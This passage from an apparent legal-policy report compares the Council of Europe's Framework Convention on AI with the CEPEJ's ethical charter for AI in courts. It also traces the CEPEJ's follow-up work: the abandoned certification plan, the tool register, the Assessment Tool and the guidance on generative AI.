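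The OECD is a better-documented source than the Charter for the treaty as a whole, since CAI listed the OECD's principles and adopted its definition of an AI system. Those principles also include fairness, transparency and accountability. The rules on people affected by automated decisions are at least as likely to come from data protection law as from the Charter, as were CAHAI's proposals on human review. The explanatory report refers to the modernised Convention 108 by name.

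The treaty's omissions are probably more informative than its similarities to the Charter. It does not include the features that made the Charter a text about courts: certified case law, design teams with judges and lawyers, and a requirement that judges always be able to go back to the decisions behind a result.

### An example: scoring the risk of reoffending

Suppose a criminal court buys a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a judge looks at the score before sentencing. The court is in a Council of Europe member state that has ratified the Framework Convention, and the Convention is in force.

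Under the Charter, the court should be very reluctant to use the program, given the CEPEJ's reservations about profiling defendants. If the court went ahead, those responsible should take particular care with data on ethnic origin or social background and correct any discrimination. The judge should be able to depart from the score and examine the data behind it. The court should tell the defendant in clear language that it is using the program, and the defendant should be able to object and have the court hear the case directly. The maker should explain how often the program errs. All of this is advice, which the court could disregard without breaking any law.

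The court is a public authority, so the state's obligations under the treaty apply in full. The treaty also covers a company acting on the court's behalf, for example under a contract to run the program. In defining AI, the drafters distinguished it from simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people, so the treaty might not cover a checklist whose points officials had chosen by hand, though it would cover a score that a program had learned from past cases.

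The state must have measures to assess the program's risks, monitor its effects and address any harm. The commentary on discrimination describes several problems that apply to such scores. The training data may not represent the people the program will assess, or the program's designers may have combined groups that they should have kept apart. People may also trust a machine's result without questioning it. The state need not consider a ban unless it regards this kind of scoring as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

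Much then depends on whether the score "substantially informed" the sentence. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, each state may define that phrase, consistently with its human rights law. A government could argue that the judge merely glanced at the score. It could also argue that the judge's own decision is all the human oversight the treaty requires. This may be formally right, but it does not help a defendant whose judge simply accepted the score.

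The defendant cannot invoke the Charter as law, and may not be able to invoke the treaty either. The treaty's articles begin with "Each Party shall" and mostly require the state to take measures, so in many countries the defendant would depend on the national law that implements the treaty. That law should give the defendant enough information to contest the sentence and a way to complain.

The defendant's strongest argument would still come from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The defendant could argue in the national courts, and ultimately in the European Court of Human Rights, that a score the defence could not examine had made the trial unfair. The new treaty would not weaken that claim, because Article 21 preserves existing rights. A national judge might also use the treaty's rules on information as a guide to what fairness requires.

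### Criticisms and the drafters' answers

The most contentious part of the treaty concerns private companies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that campaigned for states to join, urged them to commit to covering the private sector fully, but the treaty does not require this. For companies not acting for a public authority, each state chooses either to apply the treaty's principles and obligations or to take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

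The drafters replied in the explanatory report that the duty to address the risks is binding, though states may choose how to meet it. They expected states that chose the second option to develop their approach over time. This is a reasonable answer for countries with strong laws of their own. But the measures may include voluntary ones, and CAHAI had argued for a treaty because voluntary measures rely on goodwill.

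This choice can benefit companies that sell predictions to insurers or law firms, but not companies that run software for a court, because the treaty covers private actors working for public authorities. An insurer may use a prediction program against an injured person who has nothing similar, even if the court uses no AI. The CEPEJ addressed the Charter to both public bodies and private companies, so on paper it applies to these firms more directly than the treaty does.

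The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations on how the treaty will cover private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures. A legal software firm could therefore face different duties in Norway and Ukraine once both countries have ratified.

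The treaty also leaves a gap for national security. States need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. The drafters answered that international human rights law still applies to security activities, that the treaty still covers ordinary law enforcement, and that the exemption covers only the security purpose. A program used by both police and intelligence services would therefore remain under the treaty when the police used it for ordinary law enforcement.

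The exclusion should matter little for most court software, but it could matter in a terrorism or espionage trial if the prosecution relied on an intelligence service's AI analysis. The government might refuse to provide the information that Article 14 would otherwise require, and the defence would then have to rely on Article 6 and national rules of evidence. A firm that supplied the analysis could also avoid duties that would apply if it sold the same program to a court.

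The treaty's general wording is perhaps a greater problem for courts, because it affects every case. In October 2024, a group led by legal scholars and policymakers in Germany proposed an alternative, the Munich Draft, with explicit prohibitions and stricter duties for developers. CAI's drafters wrote that they had deliberately kept the principles "at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed. They also pointed out that states already have detailed human rights law, and that the treaty was not meant to create new human rights.

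Because of that flexibility, one state could require a supplier of court software to open its code to independent experts while another accepted a short list of factors, and both could claim to meet Article 8. The treaty would give suppliers little guidance on designing their products, so they would have to look to national law or technical standards.

But the same flexibility lets states use the Charter. The drafters accepted that states may carry out the treaty partly through "non-legally binding measures" and "interpretative guidance". A justice ministry could tell its courts to follow the Charter and include this in its report to the other parties. The Charter would then help put the treaty into practice, whether or not it had influenced the treaty's drafting.

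### Signatures, ratification and entry into force

The treaty was not in force in December 2026. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and it enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that condition was met. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database showed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

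The Framework Convention had ten signatories on the day it opened for signature, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania became the twenty-first on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories are fifteen of the 46 Council of Europe member states, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU.

The European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

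No EU country has signed in its own name. The EU joined for matters within its own powers, and it is less clear how far this would bind national courts on matters outside those powers. Until the treaty takes effect, a defendant in any member state who wants to challenge a risk score can rely on the European Convention on Human Rights and national law, including any applicable EU law, but has no rights under the treaty.

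## The CEPEJ's follow-up to the Charter, 2019–2026

While CAHAI and then CAI worked on the treaty, the CEPEJ tried to get courts to apply its Charter. It first planned to certify AI tools for courts but set this plan aside in 2021. Since then it has relied on a self-assessment questionnaire, a public register of tools and further guidance, all voluntary.

### The certification plan

A year after the CEPEJ adopted the Charter, its secretariat drew up terms of reference for a study of certification, the *Preliminary Feasibility Study on the Possible Establishment of a Mechanism* (2019). Matthieu Quiniou, a Paris barrister and university lecturer, wrote the study, and the CEPEJ adopted it on 8 December 2020.

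*Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services* (Quiniou, 2020) turned each of the Charter's principles into checks that a certifier could carry out. To test for discrimination, the certifier would change one detail at a time, such as a party's surname, address or income, and see whether the results changed. Predictive tools would have to use rulings without the judge's name or the court's location, so that litigants could not use them to choose a favourable court. Makers would have to publish their source code or hand it over in confidence. The certifier would also check that litigants could refuse the use of AI, and that their case would then go to an ordinary court.

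A maker would first assess its own product's effects on human rights. Approved outside bodies could then examine technical matters such as security, while the CEPEJ or a linked institute focused on human rights and discrimination. No certificate could be permanent, because machine-learning systems change. An "artificial intelligence officer" appointed by the maker would watch over the product, perhaps using monitoring software, and an inspection section could suspend or withdraw the certificate. Quiniou adapted this structure from the Council of Europe directorate that certifies pharmaceutical substances. He thought application fees could cover the running costs.

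The CEPEJ could not require anyone to apply for certification. Quiniou considered mandatory certification more suitable for courts, and he warned that under a voluntary scheme the companies with the most advanced programs might prefer to keep their code secret. An inspection section would also have been hard to reconcile with the CEPEJ's statute, which rules out supervision. Quiniou mentioned a partial agreement, which only some Council of Europe states join, as a basis for the new department, and this might have avoided the conflict. The CEPEJ would also share the blame if a certified program proved faulty.

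CAHAI, which mentioned the CEPEJ's project in its Feasibility Study, also suggested a joint certification body modelled on the medicines directorate. The shared model may mean that the people working on the two projects were in contact, but the directorate was an obvious example for anyone at the Council of Europe.

### From certification to self-assessment

The CEPEJ meant to send an action plan to the Committee of Ministers in 2021, according to a press release reproduced in The Living Library's *Feasibility study on the possible introduction of a mechanism*. In June 2021 the CEPEJ's members discussed a roadmap for a labelling scheme, but they put off the decision after talks with the European Commission, which had proposed its own AI regulation. In December the CEPEJ adopted a different roadmap (CEPEJ, 2021). The CEPEJ mentions no decision by the Committee of Ministers in its account of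 these events, so the CEPEJ itself seems to have dropped the plan.

The CEPEJ questioned the "added value and sustainability" of a label of its own because the EU had proposed compulsory certification for high-risk AI, including AI for courts, and CAHAI was about to publish its ideas for a treaty. This reasoning made sense for EU countries, where makers might otherwise have faced two sets of tests, but it was weaker for the other 20 of the Council of Europe's 47 members at the time, which EU law did not bind. Even in the EU, the main obligations for high-risk systems are now due to apply only from December 2027, according to the CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026).

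The new roadmap had five parts: a tool for assessing software against the Charter, a pilot project to try it out, an advisory board, a public register of AI systems, and training. The CEPEJ left open the possibility of a label for programs that had gone through a thorough, published assessment, but the Assessment Tool it later adopted does not provide for one.

### The advisory board and the register

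The CEPEJ set up its Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board at a meeting in Malta in June 2022. After a public call, the CEPEJ's bureau selects the board's five unpaid experts, who have included Quiniou. Under draft terms of reference from CEPEJ (2024), their tasks are to monitor AI in the justice sector, advise on how to apply the Charter, and propose new work.

The board also manages the register, the Resource Centre on Cyberjustice and AI, which opened in 2023. Most entries come from the CEPEJ's network of national contacts, but anyone can suggest a system through an online form, and the board checks it before publication. In its first report, the board counted 125 systems at the end of 2024, mostly in public institutions, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Releases First AI Advisory Report on Justice Systems*. The European Criminal Bar Association cited the board's report in a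 submission to the UN's expert on the independence of judges.

By the second report, which the CEPEJ adopted in June 2026, the register had 176 tools. It gained 51 of them in 2025, and many of these belong to two categories:

| Kind of tool | New entries in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Decision support | 33 |
| Information and assistance | 25 |
| Sorting and allocating cases, automating workflow | 14 |
| Removing names and other identifying details | 11 |
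| Document search and review | 9 |
| Recording, transcription and translation | 5 |
| Online dispute resolution | 3 |
| Predicting the outcome of cases | 2 |

"Decision support" covers programs that summarise texts or extract information as well as those that calculate sentences or compensation. The board had received no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision. Only two of the new tools predict outcomes, although the Charter focused most on that use. One, from Bulgaria, also drafts judicial documents. The board saw a shift in 2025 towards large language models, which help with legal research and drafting.

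The total is only a rough measure of AI in Europe's courts. Some countries list the parts of a larger system separately, and many of the older entries are ordinary digital tools. The register also includes general chatbots, such as Gemini and Copilot, and an Australian service for separating couples. The register does not show whether the tools work well. The board found that countries do not yet systematically collect data on their effects, and it saw no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

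### How the Assessment Tool works

Quiniou and another board member, Alexandra Tsvetkova, developed the CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter*, which was first published in 2023 and whose current edition dates from 2025. It is for officials who buy software for courts or supervise its development. They should preferably complete it before they buy or build a system, and they can ask a supplier to fill it in as part of a bid.

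The tool describes 14 risks and asks 29 questions. The first four establish who developed the system, what kind of system it is, what problem it should solve and where the court will use it. An official who cannot define the problem should reconsider using the system at all. The other 25 questions follow the Charter's five principles. For non-discrimination, the official works through one question with several follow-ups:

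1. Has anyone audited the data, the model or the results for bias? If not, the official should consider an audit before deployment.
2. Who carried out the audit, and what did they examine?
3. Did they find any bias, and could it lead to discrimination? If so, on what grounds, such as ethnic origin, age or disability?
4. What caused the bias? If nobody can tell, the official should reconsider deploying the system.
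5. Has anyone taken measures to reduce the risk? If not, and if none will follow, the official should again reconsider.

France's Cour de cassation, its highest court for civil and criminal cases, answered these questions for a program that hides personal details in judgments before publication. According to Quiniou's (2025) *Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems*, the court had audited the code, the model and the data. It had found that the program hid foreign place names less consistently than French ones, which could put people living abroad at a disadvantage. Court staff corrected this by making the model rely more on the document's structure.

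The tool is stricter than the Charter about trade secrets. It says officials should reconsider a system if nobody can audit its source code or training data and this is likely to infringe the right to a fair trial or equality of arms.

The tool is less strict than the Charter about profiling defendants. One of its questions is whether a system for decisions on imprisonment encourages release and alternative measures, but neither answer leads to a warning. A court that wanted to score defendants' risk of reoffending would therefore get no warning from this question, though it might still face problems over bias or secrecy. The tool's list of grounds for discrimination also omits socio-economic background, which the Charter included, so an official would have to add it under "other".

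### The trial and the 2025 revision

When the CEPEJ adopted the tool, it asked its secretariat to test it on an AI system. Four countries took part in 2024. The tests covered the French program, transcription software in Spain and Estonia, and Italy's GIADA 2, which assigns criminal cases. The participants found the tool easy to use and a useful addition to their own checks, but some of its questions did not suit their systems.

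All four systems were low-risk and already in use or close to it. The trial is therefore little evidence of how the tool would work for software that helps a judge decide, or of whether it would stop an official from buying a bad product. Quiniou recommended testing the tool on higher-risk systems too. He had co-written it, so his report was not an independent evaluation.

Estonia's answers show how little the tool can compel. Nobody had audited the Estonian program for bias, although the official who completed the form knew that it had difficulty with some dialects because its training data were unrepresentative. The developers had reduced the problem with richer data. In such cases, the tool advises considering an audit, but Estonia was free to ignore that advice.

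Quiniou proposed new wording for two questions in May 2025, and the CEPEJ used most of it two weeks later. Question 10, on whether a system gives its user an advantage in legal proceedings, now includes processing data during witness interviews as an example. Question 21 now specifies that secrets must not limit an audit of the source code. The CEPEJ did not adopt Quiniou's larger suggestion, separate questions for low-risk systems. A notice in the 2023 edition had forbidden people to copy or translate the tool without written permission, even though the CEPEJ wanted courts to use it. The CEPEJ removed that notice.

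### The Assessment Tool and HUDERIA

CAI adopted the HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. States can use it to carry out their duty under the treaty to manage the risks of AI, but the treaty does not require this method.

| | Assessment Tool | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Checking a court's AI system against the Charter | Assessing any AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
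| Users | Officials who buy or develop court software, and their suppliers | Public authorities and companies in any field |
| Steps | 29 questions, then discussion in a supervisory group | Analysing the context, consulting those affected, assessing the risks, planning how to reduce them |
| Legal weight | Not binding | Not binding, but can help a state comply with the treaty |

The Assessment Tool is quicker and more specific to courts, with questions on the profiling of judges and on unequal access to software. But it does not include consulting litigants or estimating how likely and how serious a harm would be, so a court could complete it and still lack the kind of assessment the treaty calls for. The CEPEJ's advisory board recognised this in *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calling the tool a "low threshold starting point" towards a full assessment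 for the justice sector.

The CEPEJ presents the tool as a complement to HUDERIA. The June 2025 edition still describes HUDERIA as "currently being designed", six months after CAI adopted it, and does not mention the Framework Convention. The CEPEJ apparently revised the questions without updating the introduction.

The board wrote that the Framework Convention needs more specific rules in each field and that the CEPEJ provides them for justice, which is roughly the division of labour that CAHAI had planned. It also reported that the CEPEJ and CAI interact regularly and that some people belong to both. Its statement that the Charter's principles are "fully reflected" in the treaty goes too far, because the treaty leaves out much of the Charter's detail on courts.

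### Guidance on generative AI

The Charter was written before courts had programs that could draft a judgment. In February 2024 the CEPEJ issued an information note for judges and other judicial professionals who use generative AI at work. Its much longer *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) build on this note and also address the authorities that run the courts. In a survey for the guidelines, 46% of 33 respondents from member states said that their courts used generative AI, mostly for summaries and other editorial help. None mentioned using it to estimate the outcome of a case.

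The guidelines advise courts to identify a problem first and to use generative AI only if simpler technology would not solve it. Courts should then proceed in phases, starting with administrative tasks, such as extracting names and dates from files, and moving on to routine documents and hearing minutes. They could let a program research case law or propose draft decisions only after good results, and only in highly standardised procedures. A judge would still have to analyse the case, decide it and approve every text. In January the advisory board had gone a little further and raised the question of automating some first-instance decisions where the stakes were low and purely financial.

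The guidelines cover judicial independence in more detail than either the Charter or the treaty. Under them, a program's output never binds a judge, and judges need not give reasons for departing from it. Judges may also opt out of receiving suggestions. This opt-out is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, according to which procedural law should determine the system's use in advance so that judges do not have to activate it. The two could be compatible if the program were on by default under the law and judges could switch it off, but the CEPEJ does not explain this.

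Under the guidelines, the use of AI in justice "shall" respect the European Convention on Human Rights, the Framework Convention, data protection law and the Charter's principles. To check compliance, the CEPEJ suggests using both its Assessment Tool and HUDERIA. A justice ministry following the guidelines would therefore have to consult the Charter as well as the Framework Convention. The CEPEJ added a model technology curriculum for judges in June 2026.

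### Whether courts use the Charter

By 2021 the CEPEJ had concluded from experience that making people aware of the Charter was not enough to get them to apply it. In *Evaluation of the Council of Europe's Independence and Efficiency of Justice sub-programme*, Smetek, Sekuła and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem across the organisation's work on justice. Their evaluation, carried out for the Council of Europe's internal oversight office, covered the CEPEJ and the advisory councils of judges and prosecutors, and drew on 261 survey responses and interviews with 105 people.

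The people consulted valued the three bodies' standards and tools highly. But the bodies had little capacity to follow up on their recommendations or monitor what states did with them, and too little money for translation. The greatest obstacle was a lack of political will in some member states. Although not specific to the Charter, these findings probably apply to it, since the CEPEJ has no system for checking which courts follow it.

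Smetek and colleagues also found that the three bodies influence the right to a fair trial in different ways. The CEPEJ mainly gives states data and diagnoses their problems, whereas the European Court of Human Rights has cited standards from the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) in its judgments. The CCJE published an opinion on technology in the courts in 2023. If a litigant objects to a court's software, the European Court of Human Rights may therefore give more weight to a CCJE opinion than to the CEPEJ's Charter.
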